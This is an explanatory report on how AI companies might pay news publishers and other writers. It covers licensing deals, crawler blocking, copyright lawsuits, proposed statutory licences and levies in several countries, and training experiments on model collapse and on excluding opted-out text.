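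In Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, which opened in February 2026, publishers set their terms, AI developers choose what to license for their answers, and Microsoft tells publishers how much of their work the developers used. This saves a small developer from negotiating with every newspaper. However, publishers rely on Microsoft to measure that use, and Microsoft is also one of the buyers.

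Very few public figures show what publishers earn from any of these systems. Counts of members or blocked crawlers don't measure earnings, because blocking a crawler brings in no money.

### How often crawlers ignore the rules

TollBit, a company that charges crawlers on publishers' behalf, found that 13% of AI crawler requests to its customers' sites ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt doesn't work. But its count could also be too low, because it leaves out crawlers that TollBit mistakes for human visitors.

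In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that it had set up new websites, used robots.txt to tell all crawlers to stay away, and then asked the AI search engine Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity gave details from the pages. Cloudflare concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, the company used another that looked like an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed this and argued that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is different from crawling.

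OpenAI uses separate crawlers to collect training data, build its search index and fetch pages needed to answer a user's question, so a publisher can block one and allow another. OpenAI argues in court that publishers who knew this and didn't block its browsing crawler implicitly gave permission. In April 2023, Times employees discussed OpenAI's instructions for blocking that crawler, but the newspaper waited almost a year to act.

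If the judge accepts the argument, publishers could lose claims over pages that ChatGPT fetched before they blocked it. This would hurt small papers that have never edited their robots.txt file the most, and it would give every publisher a strong reason to post its terms now.

### How many fetches would pay for one reporter

If a local paper charged one cent per page, it would need 10 million paid fetches a year, or about 27,400 a day, to cover a reporter who costs $100,000 a year. If it published ten stories a day and crawlers fetched only new ones, each story would need about 2,740 paid fetches. A small paper is unlikely to get that many from a handful of AI companies, especially if they store each page after fetching it once.

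One cent is still far more than most AI crawlers bring publishers per page through visits. According to PPC Land, the publishers' brief against OpenAI cites Cloudflare's chief executive as saying that in June 2025 Google took 18 pages for every visitor it sent back and OpenAI took 1,500. If each visit is worth 13 cents, the value that Harger used for Canadian news sites, the visits were worth about 0.7 cents for each page Google took and less than a hundredth of a cent for each page OpenAI took. The same calculation gives 6.5 cents for Google in 2015, when it took two pages per visitor.

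These ratios vary a lot. Cloudflare also reported in mid-2025 that OpenAI crawled 1,091 pages for each visitor it sent, and Cloudflare's July 2026 dashboard showed ratios from 118 to nearly 50,000. But at any of these ratios, a small charge would bring in more money than the visits do, as long as the crawler keeps coming.

It might not keep coming, because free copies compete with the original. The publishers' brief estimates that OpenAI's models can write a million 500-word news articles for $6,800, or 0.68 cents each. A website could pay one cent for the council story, have a model rewrite it and let every other crawler read the rewrite for free.

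### Who gets no deal

Small publishers often care more about AI systems finding them than about a fee, Kelly says, while large ones have lawyers to negotiate. Medium-sized publishers have the hardest time. They employ enough journalists to need the money, but they don't have the legal budget and aren't famous enough for OpenAI to call them.

Writers can also go unpaid when an AI company does pay. The Anthropic settlement covers only books registered with the U.S. Copyright Office in time, which excludes many foreign and self-published authors. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites, and although many were duplicates, the 480,000 books in the settlement are a small part of the total.

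### Why publishers are joining forces

An AI company can easily do without one newspaper but would find it much harder to do without most of a country's news. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News started the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, or SPUR, in February 2026. More than 40 others joined in October, including the New York Times, The Economist and The Atlantic.

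SPUR develops common technical standards and licence terms, which can prevent AI companies from setting all the standards themselves. But its members still negotiate their own prices, so SPUR can't stop one from accepting a low price and weakening the others' position, as happened in Germany when publishers gave Google free licences.

Danish publishers negotiate as one group, which has so far kept any single newspaper from undercutting the rest but hasn't produced a deal with OpenAI. The group's chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI doesn't dispute having trained on Danish articles but won't pay for them. The group announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026. No Danish news organisation has a contract with OpenAI, although several large publishers elsewhere in Europe do.

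The strength of a joint refusal depends on the law. If OpenAI can lawfully use articles without permission, the Danish group can withhold future articles but can't charge for training that has already happened.

American publishers are also cooperating in court. Three trade groups and the investigative newsroom ProPublica filed a joint brief supporting more than a dozen publishers that are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits*. Filing jointly spreads the cost of making the argument, and a win would help publishers that could not afford to sue.

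### How a fair use ruling would change the price

OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked the New York court in September 2026 to decide central questions without a trial. The outcome could also affect licence fees for other companies, because those fees depend on how likely an AI company is to owe damages. In the earlier bargaining example, a 20% chance of owing damages of 15 produced a licence fee of 3. A 60% chance would raise the fee to 9, and a ruling that the copying was fair would reduce it to zero.

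A ruling in OpenAI's favor wouldn't end all payments, since publishers could still sell fast feeds and paywalled pages. The court could also allow training but not retrieval, which would make archives less valuable and live access more valuable.

Much of the case depends on whether the copying harms the market for the original work. The publishers argue that a market for AI licences already exists and that OpenAI damages it by not paying. OpenAI calls this circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee, even when the copying is clearly fair. It points out that two California judges rejected the same argument in *Bartz* and in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case about books.

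The Times says those cases are different because the authors didn't show that AI output competed with their books, according to *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (Axios, 2026). Internal documents released in September support the claim that chatbots compete with news sites. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period" and would become more so (Davies and Guaglione, *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*, 2026). Microsoft recorded click-through rates for Times and Daily News sites that were 83% to 93% lower in its Copilot chatbot than in ordinary Bing search.

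OpenAI's expert, the economist Avi Goldfarb, found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on individual users' visits to the publishers' sites. Both findings can be true. Copilot users may click on far fewer links per question, while most people who adopt ChatGPT don't use it for news. Goldfarb's study is better evidence of the harm so far because it covers what users did across the web. Turley's comment is more relevant to future harm, which courts also consider.

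The harm must also be a kind that copyright covers. OpenAI argues that losing a reader who gets a fact from ChatGPT instead of the newspaper doesn't count, because nobody owns facts. If the court agrees, publishers could prove that they lost readers and still have no right to a fee. The American government supports OpenAI's fair use defence, and the court has set no date for a hearing.

Kelly predicts that OpenAI will settle with the Times before it goes public. A settlement might bring the Times a lot of money, but other publishers would have no ruling to rely on in their negotiations.

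### What the public figures leave out

The deals that become public are mostly large ones with well-known publishers, so their average would be far too high for a typical newspaper, as Canada's average payment is for a typical newsroom. Company accounts are rarely detailed enough to correct this. News Corp, for example, says higher content licensing revenue helped both of its newspaper divisions, but it doesn't give an amount or separate AI companies from other customers.

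The court cases have revealed less about prices than one might expect. In their brief, the authors state in a heading that OpenAI and Microsoft licensed books, but most of the details beneath it are blacked out. In January 2025 The New York Times (2025) asked the court to keep a chart of its own licensing revenue secret. This was understandable, since the next buyer could use the figures in negotiations against it. But the Times is also arguing that a market for licences exists, and other publishers can't see what buyers in that market pay.

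This secrecy helps the AI companies more than the publishers. OpenAI knows what it pays each of its roughly 20 partners, while each publisher knows only its own price. A regional newspaper offered $200,000 a year has no good way to tell whether a similar paper got twice as much.

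## Laws proposed for AI companies: statutory licences, levies and the right to refuse

Private deals mostly go to large publishers, and lawsuits can take years, according to Poynter's *A new global push would make AI companies pay for news* (March 2026). It listed Europe, Latin America and Indonesia among the places where policymakers were responding. In *Europe must make AI firms pay for data scrapping*, Schiffrin and Carlini (2026) argue that the European Union should set a fixed scale of payments because suing is slow, expensive and unfair.

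Indonesia has less freedom to act than that list suggests. In a trade agreement with the United States, it pledged not to make technology companies pay for news, according to Newstex's *Can statutory licensing fix the AI content crisis?*

### India: a licence that owners cannot refuse

India has the most detailed official proposal. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from a committee that the country's industry and trade department appointed, recommends a statutory licence for AI training. An AI company could train on any copyrighted work it can lawfully access, and the owner couldn't refuse. The company would still have to pay to get past a paywall.

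The payments would work like this:

1. A government-appointed committee sets a royalty as a percentage of the company's worldwide revenue from its AI system. It reviews the rate every three years, and either side can challenge it in court.
2. The company pays nothing while it trains. Once it earns money from the system, it pays every year and declares what kinds of work it trained on, such as text, music or film.
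3. A new nonprofit collects the money and divides it among the kinds of work in the declared proportions.
4. One organisation for each kind of work pays the owners who have registered works with it, including non-members.

The committee rejected methods of measuring what each work contributes, including the Shapley value, because nobody has shown that they work on complex generative models. It preferred a flat percentage, which India has used before. Radio stations there have paid music owners 2% of their advertising revenue.

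This design makes it hard for a company to avoid paying by removing news, as Meta did in Canada. A company can reduce the royalty only by training on its own material or material it has licensed separately, so leaving out only Indian newspapers would save it very little. The royalty would also apply to models already trained.

Basing the royalty on worldwide revenue is harder to defend. Suppose a company earns $50 billion worldwide, $1 billion of it in India. A 1% royalty would come to $500 million on worldwide revenue but $10 million on Indian revenue. If 20 countries each charged 1% of worldwide revenue, the company would owe 20% of its revenue.

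A company might also avoid the royalty by training its model in another country and still selling it to Indians. *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law & Regulation at an Indian law school, points out that India's Copyright Act applies only to copying within India. The centre also objects that the licence would cover past training while the lawful-access rule would cover only future training. That could excuse companies that trained on pirated books.

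For news, the largest gap is that the working paper barely addresses retrieval.

The plan has also stalled. The committee had promised a second paper, on AI output, by February 2026 but had not prepared one by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). In July, the Delhi High Court issued an interim order in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. The court reasoned that developing language models would become unviable if training required licences from many sources, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. A single licence that covers everything would largely avoid this problem, as it would the similar one OpenAI raised about books.

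### Europe: training and retrieval may get different rules

The European Parliament voted on 10 March 2026 to call for new rules on copyright and AI (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). It wants AI companies to compensate creators and let them opt their work out of training. Its legal affairs committee had rejected a general licence for a flat fee that January, so the Parliament's approach is quite different from India's. The vote doesn't change the law, because only the European Commission can propose EU legislation.

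The Commission consulted on copyright from late September to 3 November 2026. Two weeks after the consultation closed, Germany and ten other member states called for new rules (Euronews (2026), *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*). On 1 December, members of the Parliament voted 21 to 0, with three abstentions, to recommend that the EU's AI strategy for culture put human creativity first (Schlinger (2026), *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*). Payment therefore has plenty of political support in Europe, but there is no agreed price or method.

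A Hungarian case may settle part of the question sooner. The publisher Like Company sued Google over the use of its articles in answers from the Gemini chatbot. The EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule, but its adviser set out his view on 3 November in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026).

Szpunar treats retrieval as an online use of a news article, which brings it under the press publishers' right. Whether a particular answer needs permission still depends on what the system copies and shows. In his view, the copying involved in training falls under an EU exception for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of works. The exception allows such copying unless the owner has reserved the right to refuse. He also considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on this publisher's articles.

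If the court agrees, European publishers could seek payment for some AI answers, but those that never opted out could not claim payment for training. India's plan would do nearly the reverse. The European approach suits daily news better, but it offers much less to novelists, whose books are useful to a model mainly during training.

### The right to refuse Google's summaries

Competition regulators have concentrated on letting publishers refuse AI Overviews without losing search traffic, instead of on setting a price.

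In January 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed rules that would make Google let publishers stay in ordinary search results while keeping their content out of AI Overviews and out of the training of AI models outside search. The proposal set no fee. In a competition inquiry opened in December 2025, the European Commission is examining whether Google uses publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly or letting them refuse and still keep their search traffic.

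A right to refuse gives publishers something to bargain with, but it may not bring readers back. Suppose ten websites explain how to renew a passport and one opts out. Google can write its summary from the other nine and still put it at the top of the page. The site that refused would probably lose about as many visits as before, and it would also lose its citation in the summary. Refusal is more useful to a newspaper with exclusive reporting, or to a large group of publishers that refuse together.

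### Brazil and South Africa

Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the lower house, would let copyright owners forbid the use of their work in commercial AI training or negotiate a fee for it, directly or through a collective. The fee would take account of the AI company's size and the effect on competition. Owners would have more control than under India's plan, but a small publisher would still depend on a collective to negotiate for it.

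South Africa's competition regulator began with a dispute much like Australia's. Its provisional report in February 2025 proposed that Google pay news media R300 million to R500 million a year for three to five years. By the final report that November, Google had agreed to a package worth R688 million over five years, or about R138 million a year, less than half the minimum proposed. The main payment came from Google, and there was no general royalty on AI companies.

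| Measure | What triggers payment | Who sets the price | Who receives the money | Can owners refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's statutory licence | Revenue from a model trained on other people's works | A government-appointed committee | Owners who register works | No |
| European Parliament's position | Use in AI training | Not settled | Creators and other owners | Yes |
| Brazil's AI bill | Use in commercial AI training | The two sides, alone or through collectives | Owners | Yes |
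| South Africa's inquiry | Google's agreement with the regulator | Google and the regulator | News media | Not part of the payment |
| UK proposal for Google | No payment | Nobody | Nobody | Yes, without leaving search |
| EU competition inquiry | No payment rule yet | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | The inquiry is examining this |

### Dividing one royalty in three ways

The rule for dividing the money can matter more to a newsroom than the rate. Suppose an AI company earns $1 billion in a country and pays a 1% royalty, or $10 million. To keep the example small, only four recipients share it:

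- a national newspaper with 2 million articles and 800 journalists
- 100 local papers with 500,000 articles and 190 journalists between them
- a website that rewrites other outlets' news, with 2.4 million articles and 10 journalists
- an encyclopedia with 100,000 articles, all by volunteers.

The AI system draws on their work 10 million times in a year. It uses the newspaper 3 million times, the local papers 500,000 times, the rewriting site 1.5 million times and the encyclopedia 5 million times.

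| Recipient | By number of works ($2 each) | By use in answers ($1 each) | By journalists employed ($10,000 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | $4 million | $3 million | $8 million |
| Local papers | $1 million | $500,000 | $1.9 million |
| Rewriting site | $4.8 million | $1.5 million | $100,000 |
| Encyclopedia | $200,000 | $5 million | $0 |

Dividing the money equally among works rewards volume. The publishers suing OpenAI estimate that generating an article costs 0.68 cents, so the rewriting site could generate another 5 million for $34,000. If they all qualified, the payment per article would fall to $1. The site's income would still rise to $7.4 million, while the local papers' would fall to $500,000. Chaimanowong warns that paying by volume can reward a flood of AI content unless somebody can detect it reliably.

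India's plan has some protection against this. Owners would have to register their works, the organisations would have to filter out fakes and duplicates, and a new work couldn't earn money from a model trained before it existed. But checking millions of claims would be expensive, and an article that a model has reworded may not look like a duplicate.

The organisations could also base royalties on a score for each work. In the working paper's illustration, web traffic counts for 40% of the score and licensing for 30%, with citations, awards and social media making up the rest. The highest-scoring group of works gets 60% of the money. This would mostly reward work that is already popular. It would also reduce royalties for websites that lost readers to AI answers, even though those are the sites that need compensation.

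Paying by use comes closer to reflecting what an AI system needs from writers, and the encyclopedia finally gets a large payment. Perplexity already does something similar. It gives publishers 80% of a pool of subscription revenue and keeps the rest, according to Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*. It divides the publishers' share based on visits through its browser, citations in answers and tasks its AI assistant completes with their content.

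This works for retrieval, because the system has a record of which pages it fetched, but not for training. The money can also go to the site that rewrote a local paper's story, as in the swimming pool example.

Only paying by the number of journalists employed gives the local papers a clear reason to hire. They receive an average of $19,000 each under this rule, compared with $10,000 if payment is by number of works and $5,000 if it is by use. But the national newspaper still gets 80% of the money, and volunteers and novelists get nothing. A newspaper would also receive its full share even if it blocked every AI crawler, unless the law made access a condition of payment. So this rule does best on the first test, whether a payment leads to new writing, and worst on the second, whether that writing reaches AI systems.

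The law might do better to divide most of the news money by the number of journalists employed and keep a smaller part for reference works and forums, divided by use. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) goes further, suggesting a levy for a general fund that supports open information, with no individual right to payment. That would suit Wikipedia, whose editors already let anyone reuse their text, but somebody would still have to decide which projects deserve support.

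### Whether one licence can cover everything

Pamela Samuelson, an American copyright scholar, doubts that collective licences can work for AI. DPIIT summarises two objections from her 2024 article. The first is that earlier licences each dealt with one industry, such as music, whereas an AI system may train on text, pictures and video together. The second is that a single licence for everything would have to cover works of very different value.

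India's central collecting body answers the first objection fairly well, because an AI company would deal with only one organisation. The second is much harder to answer, because the plan divides the money by each kind of work's share of the training data but doesn't specify how to measure that share. A five-gigabyte film takes up as much space as a million news stories of five kilobytes each, so measuring by file size would give film companies nearly all the money.

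Christian Peukert, whose research on photographers who left Unsplash appears earlier, reaches a different conclusion in an economic study for the European Parliament. According to DPIIT, it favours a statutory licence without an opt-out and a modest royalty, set at the lowest rate that keeps enough new work coming. In its model, even creators do best at a middling rate, presumably because a very high rate would shrink the AI business that pays them.

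That is a sensible target, but no government today has the evidence to calculate the rate. A government could start with a low rate, track new work in each field, and adjust the rate as evidence comes in.

Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, also wants the law to guarantee payment, but he would base it on the output of AI systems instead of the copying in training. Nobody would have to prove which works a company copied, and the company couldn't avoid paying by moving the training to another country. However, the payment would be less closely tied to any particular writer, so the money would have to go to authors in general.

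Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) tries to keep payment tied to training, wherever the training takes place, by using EU rules on market access as well as copyright law. The organisation argues that even a healthy market for individual licences can't cover most of what AI companies train on, because deals are made between the largest developers and the largest content owners. The contracts that are public support this. Mistral, a French AI company, has itself called for a European levy on content.

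### Why publishers want to set their own price

Every representative of India's content industry who met the committee asked for voluntary licences, with good reason. A guaranteed licence would remove the need for private training deals, so a publisher with a strong brand could get a small share of a common fund instead of a large fee. The New York Times reportedly gets at least $20 million a year from Amazon, twice the entire royalty in the example above.

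*One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a response to the Indian plan, predicts lawsuits over how the official rate compares with what owners could have earned in a free market. Takshashila Institution's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026) similarly objects that a single official body can't discover the right price the way buyers and sellers can. The Indian think tank also doubts that the money would reach creators. It cites a labour welfare fund holding ₹5,200 crore (52 billion rupees) that officials collected but didn't pay out.

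The argument about market prices is strong for the New York Times but weak for a small local paper, because a free market can't set a price for the paper's archive if no AI company ever makes an offer. For that paper, even a badly calculated royalty could be an improvement. The Cyril Shroff Centre worries that the payment would be too small to matter, and it could easily be right. If owners registered 10 million works to share the $10 million in the example, each work would earn $1 a year.

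Extended collective licensing is a compromise between the two positions. A collecting body negotiates a price with AI companies, and the law extends the licence to copyright owners who never joined the body, unless they opt out. The New York Times could opt out and make its own deals, and a village newspaper would get paid without hiring a lawyer. The U.S. Copyright Office suggested this as a fallback if ordinary licensing fails, partly because royalty rates are hard to undo once a government has set them.

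DPIIT rejected the idea because a powerful collecting body might charge too much, which would hurt new AI companies most. Arbitration could limit that risk. The bigger weakness is that the most valuable publishers would probably opt out, and a licence without them would be worth less to AI companies and raise less money for everyone else.

### The case for adding AI companies to Australia's levy

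Australia already has a levy, but it excludes services that rely mainly on a language model, which *Australian laws to make tech companies pay for news will help* (Park, 2026) lists among the law's problems. If the levy covered them, it could raise money from AI companies without settling these copyright questions, because it doesn't depend on what a company copied or where it trained its model.

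Small publishers had asked the government to include AI companies in the news bargaining incentive. The Local and Independent News Association argued that chatbots increasingly shape how Australians get news, whether or not they sell advertising (Sinha, 2026, *Include OpenAI in Australia's news bargaining incentive, local publishers say*). It contrasted chatbots with Pinterest, which relies on advertising but isn't where people go for news. The Community Broadcasting Association of Australia wanted the law either to cover AI companies or to allow them to be added later.

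The comparison with Pinterest is convincing, because advertising revenue shows how a service makes money, not how much it uses journalism.

Still, deleting the exclusion would achieve little by itself. Suppose an AI company earns A$500 million a year from subscribers in Australia and A$20 million from advertising there. Its advertising revenue would be far below the levy's A$250 million threshold. Even with no threshold, the company would owe only A$550,000, because the levy is 2.75% of advertising revenue.

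A charge on all the chatbot's Australian revenue would raise A$14.3 million. But much of that revenue would have nothing to do with news, and the government objected to charging platforms on their total revenue for that reason. If news accounted for 5% of the chatbot's use, a charge on that share of its revenue would raise about A$715,000, enough to pay perhaps seven reporters.

So the case for including AI companies depends on what the levy is for. If it is a payment for using news, it would raise very little today, though more if people moved their news reading to chatbots. If it is a tax to fund journalism, it could reasonably apply to all of an AI company's Australian revenue, and A$14.3 million would be a useful addition.

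That second version would face the strongest American opposition. The National Foreign Trade Council, whose members include Meta, called the proposed levy a discriminatory tax on American companies even when it covered only advertising platforms. It also warned that the largest Australian publishers would gain most. Adding OpenAI to the levy might not change that, because its existing deal with News Corp covers The Australian. Under the present rules, payments of about A$2.4 million to News Corp could cancel a quarter of the A$14.3 million charge.

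## Training experiments: what models lose when human writing is missing

One argument for making AI companies pay is that their models will get worse if people write less. Researchers have tested this by training models on other models' output, and by leaving out text whose owners withhold it or want payment. Most of the declines in performance they found were small, but their tests included very few questions about the kind of facts reporters uncover.

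### Why copies of copies lose rare subjects

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 articles, one of which is about a rare disease. It learns the proportions perfectly, so each article it writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being about that disease. It writes 1,000 articles, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them covers the disease is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If none does, no later model in the chain can learn about the disease. Even if some do, there is a similar risk of losing the topic in the next round.

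| Original articles on the subject, out of 1,000 | Chance it has vanished after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 | Almost none | 0.2% | 3% |

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. In its simplest form, rare subjects disappear first, even though no model in the chain makes a mistake. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that how long a word survives is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text, so common words can last for many rounds.

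Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed collapse in a real language model, Meta's small OPT-125m, using a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model was given each passage of 64 tokens and generated the next 64, which produced an artificial collection as large as the original. Each later model trained on the previous model's output. Over the generations, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a score of 20 is about the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely words. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

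Developers normally keep their human text when they build a new model, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the original text with adding to it. They trained small models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When model output replaced the stories, the smallest model's results, converted into perplexity (lower is better), rose from 6.2 to 10.9 by the fourth round and 18.4 by the tenth. When the output was added to the originals, perplexity fell to 5.7 by the fourth round. A larger set of purely synthetic stories gave 8.8, so the benefit didn't come just from having more text.

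They also proved a version of this for a simple statistical model that fits a straight line to data. If new data replace the old, the error after n rounds is n times the error after one. If the data accumulate, the multiple is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the first-round error if the data are replaced and 1.55 times if they accumulate.

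The language experiment used TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than by people. It shows that keeping the original text prevents collapse, whoever wrote it. Children's stories also contain few rare facts for a model to lose.

### How much fresh text is enough

More recently, Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured how much fresh human text a chain of models needs. Le used very simple models that predict each word from the two before it, and trained them on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and on *Moby-Dick*. Each new model trained on a mix of the previous model's output and fresh sentences from the same book. Le also repeated Shumailov's experiment with different amounts of fresh text.

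| Fresh human text in each round | Rare words left in the Darwin text after 12 rounds | Rare words left in OPT-125m's Wikipedia text after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |

Even a little fresh text stops the decline, because it can bring back words that have vanished. A sampling calculation much like the one in the rare disease example predicted the simple models' losses to within three percentage points. Without fresh text, OPT-125m kept more rare words than that calculation predicts, probably because each round restarted from Meta's original version, which had already been trained on a large body of human writing.

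Filtering can make the loss worse. When Le kept only the output that a separate model rated as most plausible, 2% of Darwin's rare words survived, compared with 20% without a filter. A filter that favoured rare words preserved 56% of them but made the models worse at predicting Darwin's actual text. Developers can't rely on a filter to replace fresh writing because it can't distinguish unusual sentences that are true from those that are false.

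Theorists still disagree about training on mixtures of human and synthetic data. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that some harm remains unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models generally suffer more. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that adding synthetic data to the earlier data, rather than replacing it, protects models that meet certain mathematical conditions, but that some others still collapse. These proofs apply to models much simpler than ChatGPT, and the remaining harm may be too small to notice.

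The best evidence at a larger scale is more encouraging for developers. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than using ordinary ones, and training only on model-written textbooks was clearly worse. The best share of rewritten text was usually about 30%.

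This conflicts with *Strong Model Collapse* less than it seems. The proof treats synthetic data as an imperfect copy of good data, whereas Kang and colleagues started with unfiltered web pages, which a model can often improve by tidying. They also found that synthetic text helped larger models less, which fits the theory. But they tested only one round of copying, so their results are weak evidence of what happens when the web fills up with AI text over many years.

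Developers can avoid some AI-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) attributes about four-fifths of the increase in AI-written or AI-edited pages to sites with few links to the rest of the web. The best-connected sites contain the least AI text, so a crawler that favours them will collect mostly human writing.

### What rewriting adds

Rewriting web pages is now a standard way to make training text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens to find out which kinds of rewriting work best. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on an equal mix of original and rewritten pages. The models averaged 15.3 across 12 tests when pages were rewritten as maths problems and 14.8 when they were rewritten as tables, compared with 13.8 for the best ordinary web collection the researchers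 tested.

In the main comparison, a rewriting model with one billion parameters produced better training text than one with 27 billion. This suggests that rewriting helps mostly by presenting the information in a more useful form, since the much larger model would have had more knowledge to add.

The information still comes from the original page. A developer can turn the story about the town swimming pool into a table, a quiz and a list of questions, but all three depend on the reporter having learned the closing date. Rewriting therefore reduces the number of articles a developer needs to teach a model language, but somebody still has to collect the same number of facts.

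### Leaving out the sites that refuse

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested what developers lose by obeying robots.txt. They took FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every page from sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025. This cut the text by 8%. News, science and medical sites were prominent among those removed. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from the full and reduced collections.

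The model trained with the blocked sites averaged 42.5 on ten standard tests, and the one trained without them averaged 42.8. Another model, trained without the blocked sites and also without 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6. The differences are small enough to be noise.

Part of the explanation is that other sites republish the same material. The researchers found that documents sharing a 50-word passage with the New York Times website made up 0.354% of the full collection and still 0.267% of the reduced one.

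For this reason the experiment is a better guide to what one publisher can charge than to what journalism is worth to AI. Removing a newspaper's site leaves copies and rewrites of its stories in place, such as the television station's version of the swimming pool story. Those copies and rewrites would not exist if the newspaper had never sent a reporter.

The models were also too weak to show much loss of specialised knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they got 32% right; guessing would give 25%. Most of the tests cover school subjects, language and common sense, not recent events, but Fan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions about facts in New York Times articles. The model trained with the blocked sites answered 28.9% correctly and the one trained without them 27.5%, a gap of 14 questions that could easily be due to chance.

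The clearest loss was in medicine. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion. Adding the blocked medical sites at this stage raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding the blocked news sites didn't help with questions about Reuters articles, where the score went from 65.1 to 64.6.

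### How much of the web is closed

The 8% that Fan and colleagues removed is close to an earlier estimate they cite from Longpre and colleagues (2024), who put the loss at 5% to 7% of the text in three widely used web collections by April 2024. The figures cover different collections, so they don't show how fast the closed share is growing.

They may also be too low for the web as a whole. Common Crawl, the usual source of such collections, obeys robots.txt, so a site that has always blocked it may never appear. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) checked this with a sample of Slovak sites from the national registry of web addresses. Of the sites on Common Crawl's list, 2.94% had opted out of AI training, compared with 4.78% of those missing from it. Each site counts equally in these percentages, although one large newspaper's site can hold more text than the sites of thousands of small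 shops.

An opt-out doesn't always reflect a decision by the site's owner. The default settings of companies that provide websites accounted for 71% of opt-outs on the Slovak list from Common Crawl and 30% in the registry sample. Some of those owners might happily let AI companies use their pages, or might never have thought about it.

### Training only on open text

Refusals would matter less if developers could manage with text that anyone may use. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, including research papers, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia and computer code. They trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of this text. Comma averaged 54.7 across 11 tests, while five models of similar size and training length trained on unlicensed text averaged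 between 48.6 and 54.5.

The average hides some large differences. Comma scored 42.4 on MMLU, compared with 34.8 for Meta's first Llama model, and it was much better at writing code. But it scored only 62.6 to Llama's 76.2 on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a description of everyday activity. It was also behind on PIQA, a test of practical know-how. Kandpal and colleagues think this may be because open text includes few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sports.

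The models compared with Comma were also trained on older data. In a more controlled comparison of otherwise identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, the one trained on the open text averaged 40.8 and the one trained on FineWeb, a more modern web collection, averaged 43.7. The amount of open text is also a problem. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach even 2 trillion tokens. Qwen3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on 36 trillion tokens and averaged 71.3 on the 11 tests.

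Open text is free for developers, but other people paid for much of it or wrote it unpaid. Research papers from one large collection made up 27% of Comma's training text, Stack Exchange 13%, and Wikipedia and its sister sites 9%. News made up only 0.04%. Stack Exchange includes Stack Overflow, where activity has fallen since ChatGPT appeared. Developers who use open text to avoid paying publishers therefore still depend on universities, governments and volunteers.

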